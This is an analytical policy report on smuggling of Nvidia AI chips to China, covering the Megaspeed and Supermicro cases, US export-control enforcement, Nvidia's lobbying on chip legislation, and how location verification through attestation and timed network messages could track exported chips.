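In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. This timeline comes from a government statement described in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

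Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed because it resisted inspections (The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026)). Megaspeed had refused to open some boxes, according to Forlini's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes* (2026).

To Nvidia's credit, it gave up Megaspeed, a large customer, more than a year before the government restricted that company. But Nvidia did so only after investigators had asked for its records. The loss was also smaller than it may seem, because all of Megaspeed's known purchases equal about four days of Nvidia's current sales, and other buyers were waiting for the chips.

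Nvidia's decision also didn't end the supply. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports on later shipments that Bloomberg found. Server makers or distributors may already have had some of the chips when Nvidia stopped selling. A company's own no-sell list doesn't legally bind other sellers, whereas an Entity List entry does.

BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia's decision. The delay caused a dispute inside the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, but that "commerce has the pen". He reportedly confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about it at the White House, though the Commerce Department denies this (Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*).

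The listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Sellers now need a licence to supply them with anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse to grant one. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but didn't find that diversion had happened, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out.

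BIS had to name each company because it has suspended a rule that would automatically restrict firms at least half owned by companies on the list. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues that suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed company can set up a new subsidiary that isn't on the list, and sellers may not recognize the connection between the two. Mollman and Feldman report that in December Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about from the press.

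On 8 December 2026, prosecutors publicly connected Megaspeed to smuggling, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The superseding indictment expanded the case against Liaw and Chang and added Sam Shao, a Chinese executive. Sun is not one of the three defendants.

Shao allegedly paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers and used his own companies to hide who was buying. One of these companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) puts the number of servers at more than 1,000. The three charges carry a combined maximum of 30 years in prison, but Shao and Chang are fugitives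 (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026).

The Justice Department describes Megaspeed as a company that "facilitates the diversion of export-controlled technology to China" while claiming to be a legitimate cloud business (quoted in Shalev, *FBI Charges a Multibillion-Dollar Plot to Ship Nvidia Chips to China*, 2026). Megaspeed isn't a defendant. It has denied wrongdoing and says it follows US and local law (ChinaTechNews, *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). Singapore's investigation was still open in late November (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026).

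### Nvidia's leadership and its oversight

In an interview on 29 October 2026, Huang called Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed "normal" and said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs (ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026)). That is hard to reconcile with his later testimony that Megaspeed wouldn't open some boxes, unless Nvidia made the count at another time. The alleged dummy servers also show that inspectors need to know the machines they count are real.

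Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting to a relationship with Alice Huang, whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that Beijing denies she is a spy. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, so Kress was interim chief executive for less than two weeks. The Justice Department says it has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

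The important question for export enforcement is who at Nvidia decided whether Megaspeed was a safe customer. Jensen Huang told House investigators that he learned of the decision to stop selling to Megaspeed "quite a bit later". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified the next day that he had told Huang "right away" and that Huang had accepted the decision (Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026)).

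If Huang's account is correct, Nvidia's lawyers could drop a multibillion-dollar customer without asking the chief executive, which would suggest they had real independence. If Teter's is correct, the decision went through a man with a personal tie to the customer's chief executive. He didn't block it, but a compliance system shouldn't rely on him choosing not to.

The reinstatement also raised doubts about the government's independence. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that the board acted after Trump assured it that Huang posed no risk to national security. At the time, the Justice and Commerce Departments, which report to Trump, were investigating whether buyers of Nvidia's chips had diverted them. Officials now have to decide how hard to press a supplier whose chief executive the president has personally supported, though Trump's assurance doesn't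 show that he interfered with the investigations.

### How many chips get through?

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because they relied largely on press investigations and other indirect evidence.

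A month later, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025. Its reporters used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the trade. Prosecutors' figures cover only one alleged scheme, but they rest on evidence that the defendants can challenge in court.

We convert these sums into chip counts using the average price of Megaspeed's imports, about $34,000 per GPU including the rest of the server. Newer chips cost more, so we also convert the Financial Times figure at $60,000 per GPU.

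| Source | Period | Reported figure | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Median of 140,000 |
| Financial Times | Three months of 2025 | At least $1 billion | 17,000 to 29,000 |
| Supermicro indictment, alleged diversion | A few weeks of 2025 | At least $510 million | 15,000 |
| Supermicro indictment, all purchases | 2024 and 2025 | $2.5 billion | 74,000 |

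The rate the Financial Times found implies about 67,000 to 118,000 chips a year. This is below the CNAS median but of the same order of magnitude, and the newspaper counted only the sales it could identify. If prosecutors are right about the $510 million, a single scheme diverted more chips in a few weeks than the low end of the CNAS range for all of 2024. The low end therefore looks too low, at least for 2025.

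These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. They may also overlap, because the Financial Times could have counted some of the same servers as the prosecutors.

### BIS's staff and budget

BIS has between 500 and 600 employees. Its budget was about $191 million in fiscal 2025 and about $235 million in fiscal 2026. Nvidia currently takes in that much in less than five hours. Besides AI chips, BIS has to cover aircraft parts, chemicals, machine tools and anything else with both civilian and military uses. When CNAS made its estimate, one BIS officer was responsible for checks across Southeast Asia and Australia.

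More inspectors would help, but they would also need better ways to identify the machines they are shown. In the alleged scheme at Supermicro, participants prepared for a government inspection by sticking real serial numbers on fake servers. Within a week of the indictment, a House committee approved a bill that would require chipmakers to do more against smuggling (Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)).

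Reporters have found some restricted sales that the controls failed to stop. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports purchases by universities that were already under US restrictions. *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (Radio Free Asia, 2026) reports that a supercomputing centre in Jinan was still getting Nvidia products despite US sanctions.

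### How likely does punishment have to be?

Suppose a reseller can gain $150,000 by sending a $300,000 server to China, keeps that gain even if caught, and cares only about the average financial result. The gain is plausible, since the Financial Times found Nvidia servers selling in China for about 50% more than in the United States. The maximum civil penalty is usually twice the value of the sale, or $600,000 here.

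If p is the chance of being caught and paying the full penalty, the expected profit is

150,000 − 600,000p.

The reseller's expected profit falls to zero when p, the chance of being caught, is 25%, so the penalty deters the reseller only if p is higher. If the government also took back the gain, the threshold would fall to 20%. If the penalty were only 27% of the sale, as in Seagate's case, it would be about $82,000, and the reseller would profit even if the government caught every shipment.

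Nobody knows how many chips smugglers move, so the real chance of getting caught is unknown, but two cases can be roughly compared with an estimate of the total. If smuggling in both 2024 and 2025 matched the CNAS median, smugglers moved about 280,000 chips over the two years, worth about $9.5 billion at $34,000 each. Hsu's case covers $160 million. The Supermicro case adds $510 million if only the servers in the specific allegation went to China, and $2.5 billion if all the servers did. Together, the two cases would cover 7% to 28% of the total.

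The top of that range is just above the 25% threshold, but it depends on one very large case, and prosecutors haven't specifically alleged most of that case, let alone proved it. A small reseller may be much less likely to be caught. If 300,000 chips were smuggled a year, the range would fall to between 3% and 13%. Detection also may not lead to punishment, since two of the three people charged in the December indictment are fugitives.

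Many people who would risk a $600,000 fine for a large enough gain wouldn't risk years in prison for any amount of money. The threat of prison is strongest for people in the United States or in countries that will extradite them, and much weaker for a broker in China.

Investigators can also deter smuggling by tracing old sales. If the reseller ships 20 servers separately, and discovery of any one leads to the full penalty on all 20, the total gain is $3 million and the total penalty is $12 million. Deterrence still requires a 25% overall chance of getting caught, but if the chances are independent, each shipment needs only about a 1.4% chance of detection. Reliable records of who bought each server could therefore deter smuggling as much as many more inspections would.

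A smaller chance of a penalty is enough to deter ordinary suppliers, because they don't receive the smuggler's markup. A server maker that earns 10% on the same $300,000 sale gains $30,000, so a 5% chance of the full penalty would deter it. As long as Nvidia can sell every chip to a safe buyer, even a tiny chance of a penalty should matter to it. But Nvidia pays only if investigators discover the diversion and show that the company knew about it. Knowledge is much harder to show when the chips have passed through several other companies.

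## What have suppliers asked lawmakers for, and what did they get?

Congress and BIS decide which chip sales need a licence and what a seller must find out about its customers. Suppliers can lobby to change these rules. Nvidia did little lobbying of its own before 2025. It won several large concessions that year, but by December 2026 Congress was close to passing three measures that the technology industry had opposed.

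### What lobbying costs

US lobbyists have to report their income or spending every quarter. Nvidia paid two outside firms $80,000 each in the first quarter of 2024 and spent close to $1 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. Legis1, a site that compiles lobbying data, puts Nvidia's spending at more than $1.7 million for the first half of 2025 and $1.9 million for the third quarter.

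| Company | Period | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2024 | About $640,000, at the first quarter's rate |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $1.76 million |
| Anthropic | 2024 | $720,000 |
| Nvidia | First nine months of 2025 | More than $3.6 million |

Both AI developers probably spent more on lobbying than Nvidia in 2024, although they were far smaller companies. Nvidia had often left policy arguments to trade associations, according to Fortune (2025). During 2025 it hired BGR, a large Washington lobbying firm, and built an in-house team of five, some of whom had lobbied for Intel or the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the chip industry's main trade group.

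Republican Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to lobby against one of his bills. Nvidia spent about that much on all its federal lobbying in 2025. Filings list the subjects a company lobbied on but don't divide the money among them, so nobody outside Nvidia can say what it spent on a single bill. Even $5 million would be less than 5% of the technology industry's lobbying total reported in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026).

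CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* gives a larger figure. It reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel and a longtime SIA board member, helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million through the SIA to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. The SIA represents many chip companies, so the $10.5 million isn't Nvidia's own spending, though the headline could give that impression. Nvidia also belongs to the trade group Information Technology Industry Council. Nvidia's written policy is that belonging to a trade association, or even sitting on its board, doesn't mean the company agrees with the association's positions, but this is harder to accept when an Nvidia executive helps direct the lobbying.

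These sums are tiny compared with the profit at stake. Huang once estimated that China could be worth $50 billion a year, or about $37.5 billion in gross profit at Nvidia's current margin. Spending $5 million would pay off if it raised the chance of one year's full access by about one in 7,500. If nine-tenths of those sales only replaced sales to other customers, an increase of one in 750 would be enough. A supplier therefore has a financial reason to lobby even when it expects to lose, so its spending is weak evidence of how much influence it has.

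Personal access costs even less and mostly doesn't appear in the filings. Sources told CBS News that Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS.

### Six measures

| Measure | Main requirement | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Licences for advanced chips in most of the world | BIS dropped it in May 2025 and removed most of it in November 2026 |
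| GAIN AI Act | American buyers get chips before buyers in China | Congress left it out of the December 2025 defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Tracking of advanced chips shipped abroad | Expected in the next defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | A temporary ban on the best chips for China, and a review of other sales by Congress | Expected in the next defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Pressure on allies to restrict chipmaking tools | Expected in the next defence bill, in a softer form |
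| Remote Access Security Act | Export controls on renting chips over a network | Passed the House in January 2026 |

The defence bill is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to it because a president is much less likely to veto the defence budget than a separate bill about chips.

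### The AI Diffusion Rule

Nvidia publicly attacked the Diffusion Rule on the day the Biden administration announced it. A month earlier, in December 2024, Huang had declined to criticize new controls on chipmaking equipment. The difference is consistent with Nvidia's commercial interests, since the December controls mainly hurt toolmakers and memory companies, while the Diffusion Rule would have limited Nvidia's sales in all but 18 partner countries.

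Microsoft also objected, because the rule would have restricted where it could build data centres. Anthropic wanted to keep the rule and tighten parts of it. In April 2025 it warned about smugglers who had hidden chips in a fake pregnancy belly or shipped them with live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed these accounts as "tall tales".

BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, just before most of its requirements were due to apply. Nvidia got what it wanted, but so did Microsoft and many allied governments. Trump was also already discarding Biden's AI policies, so he might have dropped the rule even if Nvidia had not opposed it.

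### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their most powerful chips to American customers before selling them in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Supporters argued that this would relieve shortages at home, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025).

Nvidia said the bill addressed a problem that didn't exist, because it never deprived American customers to serve anyone else. TheFly, summarizing a New York Times report, describes a "lobbying blitz" in which Nvidia blamed the bill, a Republican proposal, on left-wing paranoia and "A.I. doomers".

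Some compute suppliers disagreed with Nvidia. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft publicly supported the bill and that Amazon had privately told Senate staff it did too. Both companies rent out Nvidia's chips, and the bill would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers in the queue. Amazon also sells a rival chip. Microsoft's support for the bill matched its interests, as had its opposition to the Diffusion Rule.

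Nvidia's opposition is harder to explain, because if American companies want every chip it can make, it loses no immediate revenue by serving them first. One explanation is that Nvidia wanted to keep Chinese developers on its software, and giving Americans priority during a shortage would amount to a ban on sales to China. Another is that it had older or reduced-performance chips that few Americans wanted, and feared the delay and paperwork of proving this.

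Congress left the measure out of the defence bill in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a "massive lobbying win". The White House had backed Nvidia, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). That week, Huang said he supported export control and wanted to ensure that "American companies have the best and the most and first" (Fortune, 2025). The measure would have legally required much of what he said he wanted.

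Nvidia's victory was only partial. A month later, BIS imposed a weaker version of the same idea, requiring exporters of the H200 to certify that sales to China wouldn't reduce supply to American customers.

### The Chip Security Act

According to Faisal, this bill would make the Commerce Department require companies to track the advanced AI chips they send abroad, either by location or through inventory checks. Its House sponsors are Bill Foster, a Democrat, and Bill Huizenga, a Republican. Foster says the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously.

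A former congressional staff member who dealt with Nvidia over several months described the company as the biggest opponent of both this bill and the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026). Until the Justice Department brought smuggling charges in 2025, Nvidia argued that no such smuggling was happening. If that had been true, tracking would have had drawbacks and no benefits.

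The Megaspeed and Supermicro cases made that argument untenable. On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman). Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its tracking software. The dispute is therefore moving from whether anyone should track chips to who should do it and what the law should require.

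### The AI Overwatch Act

Brian Mast's committee approved this bill in January 2026 in response to the H200 decision. It would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwells to China and other "countries of concern". An early version set the ban at two years. The Senate cut it to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), which the Office of Senator Jim Banks republished.

The US government already refuses to license Blackwells for China. The ban would stop the president from changing his mind, but it wouldn't reduce Nvidia's current sales. If the ban took effect at the end of 2026 and lasted exactly 18 months, it would end in mid-2028, while Trump was still in office. By then Blackwell would be well behind Nvidia's best products, and an official could describe it as old technology, as the administration did with the H20.

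The AI Overwatch Act would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, an idea borrowed from the rules for arms exports. Congress can pass a resolution against an arms sale, but the president can veto it, and Congress has never stopped a sale this way. The act's greater effect might be to inform Congress of chip sales in advance. The public learned who could buy H200s only because Mast published confidential records months after BIS had approved the licences.

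Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the defence bill's chip provisions, as Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. The Information Technology Industry Council argued that the measures could harm American competitiveness and complicate export policy. The complaint about export policy has some merit, because the bill would give Congress a role in decisions that several agencies already share.

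### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. It would give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls.

ASML has the most to lose. It expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, down from 36% in 2024. Its machines need regular repairs and spare parts, so a ban on servicing them would gradually disable tools that Chinese factories had already bought. During negotiations, lawmakers replaced a proposed ban on servicing restricted tools with a requirement to get US permission. The change is worth a lot to ASML, though Faisal doesn't identify who asked for it.

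Nvidia has mixed interests in the MATCH Act. It wants to sell to China, but it would also benefit from the bill making it harder for Huawei to get enough good chips made. The former staff member doesn't list Nvidia as a leading opponent of the bill. *Tech* similarly reports that lobbying differs across the three measures.

When senators moved to put all three measures into the defence bill in July 2026, the Chinese government called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

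### The defence bill in December 2026

By mid-October 2026, the House had passed its version of the bill, H.R. 8800, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The three chip measures were in a package of amendments to the Senate version. In July, Senate Democrats had refused to begin debate on the bill for reasons unrelated to the chip measures. They opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost.

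The White House took no public position for months. In late October, its officials privately gave congressional staff their views, according to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*. News then broke of Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that supports the measures, said it would now be "costly for the White House to back Nvidia" against Congress.

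Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Faisal calls him the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, says only that Scott signalled his support for the first time. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text, so negotiators could still change or drop any of the three measures.

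### The Remote Access Security Act

Lawmakers wrote US export law for goods and technology that cross a border, and BIS has long treated most cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access directly. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate hasn't voted on it.

BIS's November 2026 rule avoids the problem by restricting chip shipments to data centres that serve Chinese companies. The rule applies to data centres that need new American chips, or that accepted chips on condition that they would get a licence. A law on remote access itself would give BIS firmer authority over chips that arrived years ago. The AI Overwatch Act also contains language on remote access, which Republican Senator Dave McCormick backs, so part of the idea could become law through the defence bill.

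Neoclouds would lose tenants under either approach. The effect on Nvidia depends on whether other customers would rent the same chips. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule as the first policy response to the scandal over Huang. Nvidia's troubles had made it easier for the government to act against a kind of business that had worried officials for years.

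### Open-weight models and the developers' interests

Nvidia has also joined an industry statement against early restrictions on open-weight models. The United States doesn't have such restrictions. In 2024 a Commerce Department agency recommended that the government monitor the risks of these models before limiting them. The AI Diffusion Rule controlled the export of some closed models' weights but exempted open-weight models.

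The case for waiting to restrict open models is that they have clear benefits, while evidence of serious harm is still limited. But once a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies. A restriction imposed after harm occurs can apply only to later models, so an early restriction may be the only effective kind.

Any chip company would oppose losing the Chinese market, whether or not it cared about the price of models. If chip suppliers want models to be cheap, they should also defend other companies' right to give models away. Nvidia's support for the statement fits that prediction, but it isn't strong evidence, because Nvidia gave up almost nothing by signing and publishes open models itself.

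Companies that sell access to closed models have the opposite interest, since restrictions on open models would remove some of their cheapest competitors. They can also gain from export controls, because Chinese developers with fewer chips are less able to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. A rule that puts American buyers first shortens the wait for American labs. Anthropic gives national security as its reason for supporting controls, and may well mean it, but controls also serve its commercial interests, so lawmakers should judge its arguments as carefully as Nvidia's.

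### Has Nvidia captured its regulators?

Regulatory capture happens when officials serve the industry they regulate instead of the public. Senator Elizabeth Warren came close to alleging this at the December hearing, where she said the main questions were how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

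| Date | Decision | Good for Nvidia? | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence for China | No | Worry about Chinese progress in AI |
| May 2025 | BIS drops the AI Diffusion Rule | Yes | Objections from allies and cloud companies |
| August 2025 | BIS licenses the H20 | Yes, but the government wants 15% | Talks with China over rare earths |
| December 2025 | Congress leaves out the GAIN AI Act | Yes | White House opposition |
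| December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales | Yes, but with a 25% tariff | Better relations with China |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access | No | The scandal over Huang |
| December 2026 | Three measures near passage | No | The scandal and the smuggling cases |

The first decision went against Nvidia. On 9 April 2025, Feng and Allyn (2025) reported that the administration had backed away from restricting the H20 after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Nvidia later disclosed that the government had told it that same day that the H20 would need a licence. The dinner may have delayed the licence requirement.

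All of Nvidia's wins in the table came between May and December 2025, just after it expanded its lobbying. But the United States was also negotiating with China during those months, and China controls most of the world's supply of processed rare earths, which are used in magnets, motors and weapons. Tahra Hoops of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said the United States was "being forced to trade away export controls" because it lacked its own supply of rare earths (S&P Global).

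Decisions where lobbying and trade policy would lead to different results can help show which one mattered. Trade talks with China can't explain why BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, which mostly affected other countries. But in November 2025, BIS suspended its rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies as part of a trade truce in which China postponed new limits on rare earths. That rule covered every kind of export, so Nvidia was not the main beneficiary of the suspension.

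BIS's treatment of other applications in 2025 is also evidence against capture. Officials told The Wire China (2025) that export controls had become a lower priority than trade talks and that licence approvals had almost stopped, with tens of thousands of applications waiting. An agency that served exporters would have approved them. The same article reports that specialist staff were leaving and that the National Security Council had lost much of its expertise. That loss of expertise may have helped Nvidia more than lobbying could, because officials who can't assess a chip themselves have to rely more on what its seller tells them.

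Nvidia also failed to get the sale it probably wanted most, even though Huang could speak to Trump whenever he liked. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials had persuaded Trump not to discuss a reduced Blackwell chip with Xi Jinping.

The claim that Nvidia has captured the whole government is therefore too strong, but it is more plausible that the company has undue influence over particular officials. The head of BIS reportedly hurried H200 licences through, sometimes over other agencies' objections, while Nvidia's general counsel was in frequent contact with Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Huang has testified that Trump called him twice during his brief absence from Nvidia, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the company's board. None of this proves that Nvidia's wishes decided the licences.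 The Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December. His account of those conversations could be better evidence of Nvidia's influence than a count of its wins and losses.

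## How would controls built into chips work?

The Chip Security Act would make companies track exported chips, but it does not specify how. Most proposals start from a secret key that Nvidia built into its data-centre chips, from the H100 onwards, for another purpose. The key lets each chip prove its identity over a network. Engineers have proposed using that ability to check where a chip is, to report what work it has done and to stop it from working without permission, but only the location check is close to wide use.

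### Proving a chip's identity and software

Nvidia's confidential computing feature hides customers' data from the cloud company whose chips they rent. Before sending any data, a customer needs to know that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its software. The chip proves this by attestation, a signed statement about itself that outsiders can check.

In attestation, the chip signs data with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Nvidia fuses the secret key into the chip at manufacture. Each time the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, has a valid signature. The customer then sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and a description of its firmware. Because the number is new each time, an old report can't be reused.

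The customer learns from the chip's attestation report that the chip is genuine, which firmware it runs and whether confidential computing is switched on. The report doesn't include the chip's location (*5G CATS*, 2026). Nvidia runs the service that verifies the reports, so the customer also has to trust Nvidia.

Export inspectors could use the same feature. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that inspectors check serial numbers first and then confirm them through attestation by a powered-on chip. The dummy servers in the alleged Supermicro scheme would have failed attestation, because a dummy has no key to sign with, even if its label carries a real serial number.

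The main weakness is that Nvidia designed the feature to protect people who rent chips, whereas an export control may have to work against the chip's owner, who has physical access to the chip and plenty of time to tamper with it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, quotes the research organization RAND's warning that the existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

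Researchers are also looking for ways to identify a chip without a stored key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores using the tiny physical differences between chips of the same model as fingerprints. Someone would still have to record each chip's fingerprint before the chip left trusted hands.

### Checking location with timed messages

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, set out the leading method in 2024. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* relies on landmark servers, whose locations the operator knows. A landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the landmark stops the clock. No signal travels faster than light, so the time taken limits how far away the chip can be:

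maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed.

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km of the landmark, or within about 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre. These limits hold even if the message was slower in one direction, because the two journeys together can't have covered more than 3,000 km.

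All other factors can only delay the reply. The chip needs time to sign the message, network equipment needs time to pass it on, and cables rarely run in a straight line. These delays can make a nearby chip look far away but can't make a distant one look near, so a fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, while a slow one proves very little. In IAPS's data, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. At fibre speed, 356 milliseconds would allow a distance of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that slow can't rule out any location.

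The method therefore works best for proving that a chip is not in a particular place. Suppose a landmark in Singapore checks a chip that should be in a data centre nearby. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km away, and light would need 12.7 milliseconds to get there and back. Any faster reply rules out Hainan and mainland China, which is farther away. The Chinese city of Qingdao is only about 600 km from Seoul, so a landmark in Seoul would need a reply within 4 milliseconds to rule it out. For this reason, operators need more landmarks near restricted countries.

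Chips that are where they should be will often fail such a strict test. IAPS experimented with real network times and thought this might happen in more than half of cases. A regulator could instead use the speed of light in fibre, which would raise the limit in Singapore from 12.7 to 19 milliseconds. More of these chips would pass, but the result would then depend on an assumption about the signal's route as well as a law of physics.

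The calculation also assumes that the secret key has never left the chip. It locates whatever signed the reply, so if someone had copied the key, a fast reply would show only where the copy was. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that location checks need only a reliable identity from a chip, but that better physical protection for the key would make the answers much more trustworthy.

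Several landmarks can narrow down a chip's position by timing its replies. Each reply time gives a maximum distance, which draws a circle around that landmark, and the chip should be where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an alternative that uses past measurements to find the most likely location. In an unsigned technical outline titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the landmarks first time messages to one another to learn how delay relates to distance on real networks. Each landmark then sends the chip about 20 messages and keeps the fastest result because it contains the least unnecessary delay. Most GPUs need an ordinary processor to handle their network traffic, so the outline requires that this processor can pass on the GPU's signed replies but can't produce them.

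The outline cites tests in Europe that located computers to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which campaigns for the bill, gives about 50 miles (80 km). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports about 20 miles (32 km) at best. These are statistical estimates, so they lack the near-certainty of a maximum distance. They are precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres.

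GPS is far more precise, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and are too easy to fake.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared timed messages with the alternatives. They wanted an accurate, secure and repeatable method whose results outsiders could verify. Only timed messages and physical inspections met these criteria, according to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with one of the researchers. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed messages in any of them.

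CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* warns that using timed messages to track chips has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. According to the paper, the messages would raise smugglers' costs and give investigators leads to follow up with physical inspections.

A chip can respond only when it is switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method therefore can't detect diversion during shipping or storage. A chip that never responds is a useful clue only if a registry records where it should be. They suggest that BIS could also pick chips at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a US embassy or similar office. For data centres that aren't connected to the internet, the Chip Security Act would allow audits instead.

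Location checks don't address remote access either, because they reveal nothing about who is using a chip.

### What location checks cost and who runs them

Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. The server range comes from an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each, which Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also reports. The top of that range equals 14 minutes of Nvidia's current revenue. IAPS had earlier suggested that a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, a figure Ansari links to a network of only "several dozen" servers.

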